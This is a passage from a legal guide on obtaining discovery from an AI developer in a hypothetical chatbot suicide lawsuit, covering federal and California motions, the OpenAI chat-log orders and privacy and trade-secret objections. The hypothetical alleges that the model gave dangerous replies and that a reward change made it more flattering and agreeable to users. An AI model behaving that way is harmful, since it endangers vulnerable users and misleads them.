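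OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and the publishers accepted. National Law Review calls this 0.5 percent of OpenAI's logs, which cannot be right if the company had tens of billions of them, because 20 million is only 0.1 percent of 20 billion.

The two sides then disagreed about what they had agreed to. The publishers expected the whole sample. OpenAI maintained that it had only promised a sample in which the parties could search for relevant conversations. The publishers' motion led to the following sequence:

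| Date | Step | Days since the last step |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2025 | Publishers move to compel the whole sample | |
| November 7 | Judge Wang grants the motion | 23 |
| November 10 | The court's electronic system serves the order | 3 |
| November 12 | OpenAI asks her to reconsider | 2 |
| November 24 | OpenAI objects to Judge Stein | 12 |
| December 2 | Judge Wang denies reconsideration (OpenAI dates this December 3) | 8 |
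| January 5, 2026 | Judge Stein affirms | 34 |
| March 9 | Judge Wang orders production of 88 million more logs | 63 |

Judge Stein decided the publishers' motion 82 days after they filed it. By then, about 20 months had passed since their original request, and they had spent most of that time negotiating over the sample. A family that already knows which 14 runs it wants can skip that negotiation.

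OpenAI objected 17 days after the date on the order, and Judge Stein told it to explain why the objection was timely. OpenAI answered that the 14-day limit in Rule 72(a) runs from service of the order, and that it had filed on the 14th day. It also said that a pending request for reconsideration did not extend the deadline. A careful lawyer would count from the date on the order and file the objection without waiting for the magistrate judge to reconsider.

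On December 8, OpenAI asked Judge Wang to suspend her orders until Judge Stein had ruled. She refused two days later.

#### Why the judges rejected the privacy argument

OpenAI's proposed text search would have produced only a tiny part of the sample. The publishers had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, might relate to their content. For the rest, OpenAI offered only data about the general categories of use.

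Judge Wang thought the publishers should have all 20 million ChatGPT logs. She reasoned that even conversations containing none of the publishers' text could bear on OpenAI's defense of fair use, a rule that permits some copying without permission, because they showed how people used ChatGPT. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she accepted that users' privacy interests were "sincere" but found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, OpenAI's removal of identifying details, and the protective order.

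The first safeguard does not protect a user whose conversation is in the sample. OpenAI had a point about the second, since removing a name and phone number leaves in place an account of someone's illness or finances. OpenAI noted in its brief that in 2006, two Times reporters identified an America Online user from search queries that AOL had released without names. The protective order probably protects users most, because it restricts what the lawyers and experts can do with the conversations. OpenAI, which complied with the order, has also described access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data.

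Judge Wang had also relied on an order in *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, a California copyright case in which Anthropic had to produce an entire sample of five million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so the California judge never had to consider users' privacy.

Before Judge Stein, OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which the Second Circuit took the unusual step of granting mandamus against a discovery order. The trial judge in that case had ordered insider trading defendants to give the government thousands of wiretapped conversations without first limiting them to the relevant ones. Judge Stein found the privacy interest in those calls much greater because investigators had recorded them secretly and perhaps illegally. ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI, and nobody disputed that the company could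 lawfully keep them. That difference is real, but the users had not agreed to share their conversations with a newspaper's lawyers.

He also found no authority requiring Judge Wang to choose the least burdensome form of discovery or explain why she rejected OpenAI's alternative. He wrote that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law," as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

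In its first brief, OpenAI also argued from the wording of Rule 37 that a court can compel only what a party "requested under Rule 34," and that the publishers had requested logs related to their content, not every log in a sample. This is a good technical point, but OpenAI did not raise it as a separate ground in its updated brief of December 10, and the order stood. The family can avoid this problem by using its original Rule 34 request to ask for every conversation from each run.

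#### The March order

The publishers used the right they had kept to ask for more than 20 million logs. On March 9, 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further "reservoirs" of 78 million and 10 million logs, as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World. MLex's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described the logs as recently discovered. The parties had to work out how to remove identifying details from the logs.

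With the original sample, the total came to 108 million, or 90 percent of the 120 million that the publishers had first asked the judge to order. This result supports only limited conclusions because the March order was short and Judge Wang promised to explain her reasons later, Bloomberg Law reported. The logs also may not have affected any ruling on the merits yet. In early November 2026, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

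### Asking for discovery early

Under Rule 26(d), a judge can let the family start some discovery before the planning conference. Federal judges in Northern California require good cause, meaning that the need for early evidence outweighs the harm to the other side.

Apple won part of such a motion in October 2026. It had sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees on July 10, alleging that the employees took trade secrets to help OpenAI develop consumer hardware. District Judge Edward Davila ruled 95 days after Apple sued, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026).

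The judge ordered the defendants to produce device copies they had already made for the case, materials used to interview Apple employees for OpenAI's hardware group, and messages between two named people. The defendants had 14 days to comply, or five for anything they had already collected. Apple could also depose three people and the companies.

Judge Davila refused an early request for "all documents" about OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He postponed ruling on every request that used the term "Apple Originated Information," which he called "amorphous as currently defined," and gave Apple five days to confer with the defendants and propose a better definition.

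The risk of losing evidence helped Apple get early discovery. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reported that the judge called Apple's concern about preserving logs and other technical traces "well-taken." The two sides' experts disagreed about what had happened on one employee's devices, and the judge did not decide who was right. Apple therefore got discovery without first proving that anyone had destroyed evidence. It did have some evidence of the risk, including its expert's conclusion that one former employee had told another person to have Apple devices restored.

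The family would need something similar, such as a retention schedule under which the developer deletes agent logs or intermediate model versions after a fixed period. A general fear that companies delete things will not be enough. The family should first ask the developer in writing to preserve the Harbor files. If the developer will not confirm that it has stopped automatic deletion, the family can file a narrow motion for the existing agent logs, the retention schedule and a list of saved model versions. A request for "all documents about self-harm testing" would probably fail for the same reason as Apple's request about batteries.

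Early discovery cannot restore a log that the developer's software deleted long before the family sued. It may show that a backup exists, or at least when the deletion happened.

### A motion for record A

The family's part of a joint letter might read:

> Request 4(b) covers the full conversations and scores from the 14 runs of Harbor between February 1 and June 10, 2025. The conversations are relevant to whether Model X was defective and what the developer knew before release. The developer produced a nine-page summary that omits the prompts and replies, so an expert cannot check the scores. Its witness testified that the experiment tracker stores every conversation under a run number, and the developer has submitted no estimate of how long an export would take. The requester asks the court to order production of all 14 runs as JSON or CSV files within 14 days, under the protective order.

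This letter gives the judge a definite group of files and a deadline, and it answers the complaint about burden with the developer's own testimony. If each run had 600 conversations, the family would be asking for 8,400 in total. Simulated users wrote the messages, so most of the privacy argument from New York should not apply.

The developer may offer to search the runs itself and produce only the conversations that its grading software marked as dangerous. The family can oppose this by citing Judge Wang's order for the full sample and her reasoning about fair use. Under that reasoning, if the developer defends the case by arguing that Model X almost always responded safely, it makes the safe conversations relevant.

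The rulings, however, concerned conversations with the public. Neither judge had to decide whether a company's test prompts and grading instructions are trade secrets, or whether disclosing them would help people get around its safeguards. Judges in California, Texas, or even New York can also disagree with the rulings, because one trial judge's decision does not bind another.

Judge Stein's affirmance is also weaker support than it first appears, because he decided only that Judge Wang's choice was permissible. If she had accepted OpenAI's search proposal instead, he might well have affirmed that too.

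The family may have a harder time obtaining real conversations from other users at risk of suicide. The developer could cite *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), in which a New York magistrate judge ordered a search for relevant chats between a weight-loss company and its customers instead of full production, partly because the chats contained so much personal information. Judge Wang distinguished *Noom* on the ground that every ChatGPT log in the sample was relevant. The family could make that argument about conversations already limited to self-harm, but those would also be among the most private that a chatbot company holds. Filing a separate motion for them would be sensible, so that a dispute over strangers' privacy does not delay the 14 Harbor runs.

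## Filing the motion in California superior court

If the family sues in San Francisco Superior Court instead, its lawyers must choose among three motions. Federal Rule 37(a) covers a developer that ignores a request, answers it inadequately or fails to produce records it agreed to produce. California covers these failures in separate sections of its Code of Civil Procedure, with different deadlines and paperwork.

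### Choosing the right motion

Suppose the developer ignores the family's second set of requests, which concerns Model X's memory feature. It answers the request for record A with objections and the nine-page summary. For record B, it promises in writing to produce the launch reviews, but three months later it has sent nothing.

Under section 2031.300, a developer that misses the 30-day deadline to respond to a request loses its objections, even those based on privilege. The judge can restore them if the developer missed the deadline through mistake, inadvertence or excusable neglect and has since served a proper response. The family can move to compel a response without conferring with the developer first. Plaintiff Magazine's *The “how to” for motions to compel* notes that motions over a complete failure to respond have no time limit.

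Section 2031.310 covers the inadequate answer on record A. It allows a motion to compel on three grounds: the other side's promise to comply is incomplete, its claim that it cannot comply is inadequate or evasive, or its objection is too general or has no merit. The Santa Barbara Superior Court quoted these grounds in a ruling on a motion about 14 requests.

Section 2031.320 applies to record B, which the developer agreed to produce but did not. In *Standon Co. v. Superior Court* (1990), the California Court of Appeal held that a party moving under this section only has to show that the other side failed to produce what it had agreed to.

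| | No response (2031.300) | Inadequate response (2031.310) | Broken promise (2031.320) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to give notice | None fixed | 45 days | None fixed |
| Specific facts showing good cause | No | Yes | No |
| Meet-and-confer declaration | No | Yes | Not in the section, but sensible |
| Separate statement | No | Yes, unless the judge allows an outline | Not on the rule's list, but safer to file |

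A judge must ordinarily hear any of these motions by the 15th day before the date first set for trial.

The developer's wording can make the choice difficult. If it agrees to produce "responsive documents" about Harbor "subject to its objections," the family might treat the missing conversations as a broken promise. The developer could reply that it promised only the summary. By then, the 45 days for challenging its response might have passed. The family should therefore file under section 2031.310 whenever a promise comes with objections.

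### The 45-day limit

Under section 2031.310(c), reproduced by FindLaw, a party that does not give notice of its motion in time "waives any right to compel a further response." A superior court ruling (rulings.law, 2022) described this deadline as jurisdictional, which means the judge has no power to order further responses after it passes.

The 45 days run from the date the developer serves its verified response, meaning one that an officer or agent of the company has signed under oath. A supplemental verified response starts a new period. The two sides can also agree in writing on a specific later date, but a promise by telephone that more documents are coming does not extend the deadline.

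Companies often send a response first and the signed verification later. In *Golf & Tennis Pro Shop v. Superior Court* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that when a response mixes answers with objections, the period for filing the motion begins only when the company serves the verification. A response made up entirely of objections needs no verification, so a careful lawyer would count from the day the developer served the response.

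The family's deadline is five days later if the developer mailed its response within California, as Plaintiff Magazine's *Motion to compel, or motion to compel further?* mentions, and two court days later if the developer served it electronically. If the developer sends a mixed response on March 2, 2026 and serves the verification electronically on March 16, the 45th day is April 30, and the two extra court days move the deadline to May 4.

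The hearing can be later. Section 1005 requires the family to file and serve its papers at least 16 court days before the hearing, plus two court days if it serves them electronically. If it serves them electronically on May 4, the earliest possible hearing date is May 29, since Memorial Day doesn't count as a court day. The developer's opposition is due nine court days before the hearing, and the family's reply is due five court days before. The court's calendar may push the hearing back by weeks.

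A family that misses the deadline may have another way to get the records. In *Carter v. Superior Court* (1990), the Court of Appeal allowed a party who had missed the deadline on a request for production to ask for the same documents in a deposition notice. The family could depose the engineer who ran Harbor and require her to bring the conversations. Planning on this would be unwise, though, because the developer will object and the dispute will start again.

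### Good cause and the conference

A motion under section 2031.310 must give "specific facts showing good cause." In one case, the Calaveras Superior Court (2021) said this requirement makes the burden higher for documents than for interrogatories.

The family's lawyers might state in a declaration that the user exchanged 212 messages with Model X on his last night, that Harbor tested the same model in long conversations, and that the summary omits every reply. These are specific facts, unlike the general assertion that "the records are highly relevant to the issues in this case." Once the family has shown good cause, the developer must justify its objections, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Kirkland v. Superior Court* (2002). If the developer says that its test logs are too expensive to retrieve, section 2031.310(d) requires it to prove that.

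The motion also needs a declaration describing a reasonable, good-faith attempt to settle each issue informally. In *Obregon v. Superior Court* (1998), the Court of Appeal found a single letter sent shortly before the deadline too little effort for that dispute. It added that a trial judge can order the parties to keep talking instead of denying the motion. The family should write within about the first week and speak to the developer's lawyers well before day 45. If the talks are going well in the sixth week, the family should ask for a signed extension.

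Judges in complex cases often want an informal conference before anyone files a discovery motion. Requesting one does not by itself pause the deadline for filing the motion, so the same advice applies.

### When the developer says it cannot comply

Section 2031.230 is one of the most useful parts of the California procedure for this family. A party that says it cannot comply must affirm that it made "a diligent search and a reasonable inquiry," explain why it cannot comply, and give the name and address of anyone "known or believed" to have the item (Public.Law, *Code of Civil Procedure section 2031.230*).

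A common answer falls well short of this:

> After a reasonable search, the developer has located no responsive documents.

The family cannot tell from that sentence whether the records never existed, whether software deleted them, or whether a contractor has them. A proper answer about the missing parts of record A might read:

> The developer made a diligent search and a reasonable inquiry. The developer's software has destroyed the agent's logs for runs 1 to 9. The reviewers' notes have never been in the developer's possession, custody or control. The developer believes that [contractor], at [address], has them.

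Each permitted reason gives the family something different to do next:

| Reason | Next step |
|---|---|
| The record never existed | Use the sworn answer in the negligence claim, and ask to test the model |
| Someone or something destroyed it | Ask when, under what retention schedule, and whether a backup survives |
| It is lost, misplaced or stolen | Depose the last person known to have had it |
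| The developer never had it, or no longer does | Subpoena the person or firm that the developer names |

The word "believed" matters when the developer is unsure who has a record. If two outside firms reviewed flagged accounts and the developer doesn't know which one handled the user's, it should name any firm it believes has the notes for record C. The duty also covers foreign companies, so an American developer that says its Irish affiliate did the review must give the affiliate's name and address, even if a California judge cannot make the affiliate produce anything.

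The statute does not require the developer to say when it destroyed a record or whether it searched the experiment tracker. The officer who signs may know nothing about the agent that ran the tests overnight and may rely entirely on an engineer. The family can ask about all of this at a deposition. If a lawyer signs for the company, section 2031.250 lets the family question that lawyer about where the information came from.

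A statement that was true when made can also become outdated. In federal court, Rule 26(e) requires a party to correct a response when it learns that the response was materially incomplete. California has no such general duty, but section 2031.050 lets the family serve a supplemental request for later-acquired or later-discovered material twice before the court first sets a trial date and once afterward. The family should use all three requests, because a developer may find an old archive of test logs long after it has sworn that none exist.

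### The separate statement

Most of the labor in a California motion goes into the separate statement. The governing rule of court, *Rule 3.1345. Format of discovery motions*, requires an entry for every request in dispute. Under subdivision (c), an entry contains:

1. The full text of the request.
2. The full text of the response, with any later response. The family has to copy out the developer's objections even if they are identical in 40 places.
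3. The factual and legal reasons to compel more. The judge will spend most time on this part, and stock paragraphs do the family as little good here as they do the developer in its objections.
4. Any definitions and instructions needed to understand the request. "Harbor" means nothing to a judge without one.
5. Any other request and response on which this one depends. If the developer answers Request 13 with "see response to Request 12," the entry for Request 13 must include both.
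6. A summary of any other document that the family relies on, such as the complaint or deposition testimony.

The motion must also identify each request by set and number, under subdivision (d).

The family cannot incorporate material into the separate statement by reference, because a judge should be able to understand the whole dispute from it without opening the original requests or an exhibit. The rule is less clear about references from one part of the statement to another. "For the reasons given under Request 12" does not send the judge to another document, but subdivision (c) requires reasons for each matter in dispute, and a strict judge might want them repeated.

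Subdivision (b) has two exceptions. The family needs no separate statement if the developer has not responded, since there is no response to quote. The judge can also let the family file a concise outline of each disputed request and response instead. This option is fairly new. In a bill from the California Legislature (2013), section 2031.310 had two requirements for the motion. The current section also provides for the outline, and the Judicial Council added a matching exception to the court rule in the rule's latest amendment, effective January 1, 2020.

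The family must get permission before relying on that exception. In *Mills v. U.S. Bank* (2008), the Court of Appeal upheld the denial of a motion to compel that lacked a separate statement. A judge can excuse the omission, but if the judge denies the motion, the 45 days will probably have passed by then.

#### An entry for record A

Suppose the family made the Harbor conversations and scores a request of their own. The entry could read:

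> Set One, Request 12
>
> Text of request: For each run of Harbor between February 1 and June 10, 2025, on any version of Model X considered for release, the full conversations and the score for each one, as JSON or CSV files with run identification numbers.
>
> Definition: "Harbor" means the evaluation that employees called by that name, in all its versions.
>
> Response: The developer objects that this request is overbroad and unduly burdensome and seeks confidential information. Subject to and without waiving these objections, the developer will produce a summary of results.
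>
> Further response: None.
>
> Reasons to compel: The complaint alleges that Model X gave dangerous replies in long conversations about suicide and that the developer knew this before release. Harbor tested the model in such conversations. The developer's summary omits the prompts and replies, so an expert cannot check the scores or see how the model failed. The developer's tracker is the only complete source. The offer of a summary is an incomplete statement of compliance, because the request asked for conversations and scores. The burden objection is too general, because the developer has not estimated the time or cost of an export. Confidentiality does not justify withholding the files, because the requester has offered to accept them under a protective order. See Code of Civil Procedure sections 2017.010 and 2031.310(a)(1) and (a)(3).
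>
> Other material: The company's witness identified 14 runs of Harbor and testified that the experiment tracker stores every conversation under a run number (deposition, pages 61 to 64).

### Sixty disputed requests

That entry has about 250 words. California lawyers file on paper with 28 numbered lines to a page, which holds roughly 280 double-spaced words. At that rate, 60 such entries would fill about 54 pages. Most real entries are longer because developers' objections can run to half a page and lawyers cite cases in reply. At 700 words each, 60 entries would fill 150 pages. The memorandum of law filed with the motion is ordinarily limited to 15 pages, and a joint letter in federal court might be limited to five.

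For a handful of requests, the format helps the family because the judge sees the request for conversations directly above an offer of a summary and hardly needs the argument. The family's lawyers also find out, as they draft the entries, which requests they cannot justify.

Arguing each request separately works badly when the requests overlap, as they will if the family wrote them before it knew what the developer had. The Harbor conversations might be responsive to Request 12 on test results, Request 19 on known risks, Request 27 on the release decision and Request 33 on rejected versions. The family would have to explain four times why it needs the same export. The judge might then grant Request 12 for the final version of the model and deny Request 33 as too broad, leaving both sides to argue about whether the order covers the runs on rejected versions.

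Records the family doesn't know about are a harder problem. An entry compares the family's request with the developer's response. If the developer agrees to produce "responsive evaluation results" but leaves out a run, neither text shows that it is missing. The family would have to summarize any outside evidence of that run in the last part of the entry.

In California, if the family moves on only its ten most important requests and leaves the other 50 for later, it will lose the right to compel further responses to those 50 when the 45 days run out. The same approach carries little risk in federal court. Before narrowing the motion in California, the family should ask the developer for a written extension on the 50 requests. The developer has a reason to agree, since its own lawyers would otherwise have to answer a 150-page document.

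If the judge allows a concise outline, the family could organize it by where the records are:

| Source | Requests (Set One) | Response | Order sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment tracker | 12, 19, 27, 33 | Summary only | Export of all 14 runs, with conversations and scores |
| Launch-review folder | 38, 39 | Objection that "agreeable" is vague | Each review of a change to tone or flattery, with comments |
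| Outside reviewer's tickets | 44 | "No responsive documents located" | A statement that complies with section 2031.230 |

This would take perhaps five pages, with the wording of the seven requests and responses attached. The judge could also make one ruling for each source, which would avoid the conflict between Requests 12 and 33. The family should ask for permission at the first case management conference, before any deadline starts running.

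### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

A family suing OpenAI in California may also be unable to file a discovery motion for some time. The state can bring similar cases from different counties before one judge in a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven suits asked to have their cases coordinated with the Raines' case in this way. They predicted depositions of at least 20 company witnesses and said that discovery had not begun in any of the eight cases.

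Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for coordination in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3. By then four more suits had come in, so the order covered 12. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the cases.

The judge stayed all 12 cases until a trial judge was assigned to the coordinated proceeding. During the stay, nobody could file a discovery motion or challenge the pleadings. Parties who had already exchanged requests and disagreed about the responses still had to meet and confer in good faith. A plaintiff who had received an evasive response could therefore raise it with OpenAI but could not ask a judge to compel a better one.

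The order does not mention the 45-day limit. A family in this position should get a written extension to a date well after the stay ends. A plaintiff might argue that the period cannot run while a court forbids the motion. That argument seems fair, but relying on it would risk missing a jurisdictional deadline.

The Judicial Council, which oversees the state's courts, then ordered that cases from Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and San Diego counties be coordinated in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. On August 4, almost a year after the Raines sued, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, had appointed four co-lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a steering committee of six. He told them to work "without undue disagreement or delay" and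 said he would restructure the team if they failed to cooperate.

On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. A suit can join the coordinated cases only through a formal notice. Judge Murphy left out a suit by Taylor Rose Knowlton because it appeared only in a spreadsheet that lawyers had emailed to the court, and he had no evidence that they had given proper notice.

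Coordination should help a family that joins get records A and B. Every plaintiff who used the same model wants the same tests and training decisions, so one well-funded team can litigate those requests once for everyone. But the family gives up control over the wording and timing of the requests. The lead lawyers may not treat record C as urgent, because it concerns a single account. The family should ask early for a schedule that lets each plaintiff request their own account records while the shared disputes continue.

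### Jane Doe's request for early discovery

A plaintiff in danger can get some records much sooner. In April 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe asked the San Francisco court, on a few days' notice, for emergency orders against OpenAI. According to her lawyers' filing, Edelson PC's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her and to encode a death threat. A criminal court had just ordered his release from custody.

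A California plaintiff must ordinarily wait until 10 days after serving the summons before requesting documents. A judge can shorten that wait, and the usual 30 days for a response, for good cause. Doe asked for expedited discovery on the ground that OpenAI had:

- the man's complete chat logs and account activity
- internal communications about an automated "Mass Casualty Weapons" flag on his account, and about the decision to restore his access
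- records of how OpenAI handled the abuse report she sent in November 2025

Record C closely resembles the last two items. Doe could describe those items so exactly because the man had blind-copied her on his emails with OpenAI. Her lawyers say she learned from those emails that the company had deactivated his account around August 28, 2025, rejected his appeal, then reversed itself the next day and apologized for the inconvenience. The family in the hypothetical should search their relative's inbox for similar warnings and suspension notices before drafting anything.

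Judge Harold Kahn heard the application on April 13, four days after Doe sued. He ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported. Even if OpenAI had received the summons on the day she sued, Doe could not have served an ordinary request until April 19.

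Neither Bloomberg Government nor The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026) reported a ruling on the communications about the flag or the abuse report. The case therefore offers good support for early access to conversations, but much weaker support for early access to a company's internal records of its review of them.

The law professor Eugene Volokh, who wrote the second write-up, was troubled that the court had restricted a man who was not a party and had no chance to speak. OpenAI had raised a related point at the hearing, citing a Supreme Court decision against broad bans on using internet platforms. Both were concerned about the suspension of the man's user account, but he was also absent when the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over his chats.

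The family cannot show the kind of danger that Doe did, because the user has died. As in federal court, its best ground for early discovery is the risk that the evidence will be deleted under a retention schedule. The family could ask the judge to order the developer to produce the flag history and the reviewer's notes within 10 days. It could leave the written policies and staff emails for an ordinary request, since a judge is more likely to set a short deadline for two small files from one account.

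## Answering objections about trade secrets, user privacy, burden and security

In any court, the developer will probably object that the records contain trade secrets, would expose other users' private information, would cost too much to retrieve, and could help someone do harm. Each objection may be valid for some part of a record. Judges often order production subject to conditions, so the family should decide beforehand which conditions it can accept.

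### Trade secrets

In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), the Supreme Court noted that there is "no absolute privilege for trade secrets." Rule 26(c)(1)(G) lets a federal judge who finds good cause order that a party need not reveal a trade secret, or need reveal it only in a specified way. The developer must first show that the material is secret and that disclosure would harm the company. The family must then show that the material is relevant and needed, and the judge weighs that need against the harm.

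The developer's head of testing might swear that the Harbor scripts took a year to write and that a rival could copy them in a day. That would be reasonable evidence that the scripts are a trade secret. A bad score would be much harder to defend as a trade secret, because embarrassment is not competitive harm.

California law protects trade secrets somewhat more. Section 1060 of its Evidence Code lets the owner refuse to disclose a trade secret unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), plaintiffs who blamed an accident on a tire wanted the formula for its rubber. The Court of Appeal required them to show with particularity that they needed the formula to prove their case, and found that their expert had not done so. The family's expert should therefore explain in a declaration why the summary of Harbor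 is not enough.

The usual compromise is to limit who sees the material. Under a counsel-only designation, the family's outside lawyers and approved experts can read a file but the family can't. That is tolerable for reward settings but would be a bad compromise for record C, because the parents couldn't read what a reviewer wrote about their own child.

For the most sensitive files, the developer may insist on a secure review room. The Northern District of California publishes a model protective order under which lawyers and experts inspect source code on a secured computer with no internet access. Developers sometimes object, with good reason, to an expert who also consults for a competitor, so the family should choose one who doesn't.

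#### The dataset OpenAI had to produce

The book authors suing OpenAI in *Tremblay* first agreed to view the training data on a locked-down computer in a secure room at the company's San Francisco headquarters, Futurism reported. One dataset used to train GPT-4, English Colang, was apparently difficult to navigate under the agreed inspection rules, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI ordered to turn over “English Colang Dataset” to book authors* (2025).

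The authors asked for a complete copy of English Colang. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Provide Training Dataset to Authors in Suit* (2025), they told the court that the dataset's web pages "very likely" contained their work. OpenAI had already produced two other datasets that allegedly contained pirated books, and it offered the part of English Colang made up of documents of at least 20,000 words. The authors replied that they could not find every infringement that way. OpenAI said that producing the whole dataset would be burdensome and would put it on a less secure system.

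In late January 2025, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered OpenAI to produce the entire dataset in its original format. According to Debevoise, he also let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications out of the public record and told the parties to file an updated security protocol under seal. The security argument changed how OpenAI produced the data but did not prevent production.

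Earlier that month, the same judge had ordered OpenAI to let the authors inspect the text used to pretrain certain models still in development, including Orion, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Tremblay plaintiffs seek discovery re torrents from OpenAI* (2025). That order helps rebut the claim that everything about an unreleased model is too secret to show. But it covered only models that had finished pretraining and that OpenAI intended for production, so it is weaker support for a request about versions of Model X that the developer never meant to release.

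#### The source code OpenAI could keep

A year later OpenAI won a similar dispute. X Corp. and xAI wanted OpenAI's source code for their antitrust case over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone. They said they needed it to answer any defense that Apple could not feasibly have added their chatbot, Grok, or used several chatbots at once. On January 22, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas (2026) refused the request on two grounds.

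Magistrate Judge Hal Ray first found OpenAI's code irrelevant because he could not see how it would help prove the claim that Apple and OpenAI had unlawfully shut Grok out.

He then held that even if the code were relevant, producing it would be disproportionate. A party requesting something so sensitive "would have to show that it had attempted to gather the necessary information" from other sources first, and X and xAI had not done so. OpenAI had already produced technical information about the interfaces that connect its software to Apple's. It had also offered to enter a stipulation (a binding agreement about the case) that either neither side would rely on proprietary source code as evidence or nobody would argue infeasibility based on source code. X and xAI rejected both options.

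The two rulings are easy to reconcile. In *Tremblay*, the dataset was direct evidence of the copying the authors alleged, and they had already tried inspection. In Texas, the code was at best indirect evidence on one possible defense, and xAI competes with OpenAI. The family's request for the Harbor conversations looks much more like the authors', because those conversations are direct evidence of how Model X behaved.

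Record B is more exposed to the Texas reasoning if the family asks for the reward code. Rule 26 doesn't expressly require a party to exhaust less sensitive sources first, and Judge Ray had already decided the dispute on relevance, so another judge might not impose his condition. But the family can meet it with little effort by starting with the launch reviews, the before-and-after test results and the testimony of whoever approved the change. If those documents show that the team increased the reward for replies users liked, the family may not need the code. If they describe the change only as a "tuning update" and the witness cannot explain it, the family can show that the less sensitive sources were inadequate, a showing that X and xAI lacked.

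The developer may also offer a stipulation, perhaps that the change made Model X more agreeable. The family should be careful about accepting it, because it could replace the code but not a memo in which an employee predicted harm.

### User privacy and the Stored Communications Act

Privacy is a weak objection to producing a user's conversations to the user's family, but a serious one if the family asks for other users' conversations, which might show that the developer knew of similar cases.

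Privacy objections generally fall under Rule 26(c) too, which lets a judge protect people from embarrassment and oppression. In California, the state constitution also protects privacy. Under *Williams*, the objector must show a legally protected interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious intrusion, which the judge weighs against the need for the evidence. In the New York copyright litigation, OpenAI (2025) called the order for 20 million ChatGPT logs "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal district court, but still had to comply.

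The Stored Communications Act could be a much bigger obstacle, because a judge cannot weigh a statutory ban against the family's need. Congress passed the Act in 1986 to limit what communications companies may disclose. It covers electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which offer the public storage or processing. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, neither kind of provider may "knowingly divulge" the contents of the communications it holds, unless a listed exception applies.

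Those exceptions do not include civil discovery. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) collects decisions that refused to enforce civil demands on AOL, Facebook, MySpace and YouTube. YouTube was the defendant in its case, so a family can't assume that the ban stops applying when the provider is a party.

#### Whether the Act covers chatbots

In mid-2026, Colorado Lawyer found no reported decision directly addressing whether a conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication. In its view, the Act probably applies.

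The privacy scholar Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, is more confident. She points out that for over 20 years courts have treated data passing between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer is at the other end. Courts have also treated search queries as the contents of communications. By that logic, both the prompt and the reply qualify. She adds that a federal agent cited the Act in a warrant application to OpenAI, but concedes that the agent may have just copied an old template.

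The panelists at a 2026 privacy conference, described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, also thought the Act probably covers many chatbots. They acknowledged that its outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise.

A 2024 California Court of Appeal decision supports a good argument on the other side. A murder defendant had demanded social media records from Meta and Snap, and the court held that the companies' ability to access and use customers' information for their own business takes them outside the Act. Many AI developers use conversations to improve their models, so the same reasoning could apply to them. The argument would be weaker where a customer has opted out or a business contract forbids such use.

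That ruling may not stand, however. A Lawfare article called it "sweeping" and urged the state's Supreme Court to reverse it. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case in September 2024, and the parties finished their briefs in January 2025, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. A Court of Appeal decision does not bind trial judges while the Supreme Court is reviewing it, so the family should check the case's status before citing it.

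Two trial court rulings in 2026 came close to the question. In June, a New York state judge quashed a subpoena for one person's ChatGPT records (The Law Reporters, *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, 2026), but she did so because the chats were legal research and work product. In December, OpenAI cited the Act as a reason to keep documents sealed, and a federal judge in California found that the company had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. That failure of proof does not settle what the statute means, but it does suggest that a developer relying on the Act needs to do more than cite it in passing.

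#### Ways around the objection

The family can rely on consent for their relative's account. The Act lets a provider disclose contents with the user's lawful consent, and in *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017) Massachusetts's highest court held that the personal representatives of a dead man's estate could consent for him. Other states' courts need not agree, but a signed consent from the estate leaves the developer little reason to refuse. The family may also be able to log in and export the chats.

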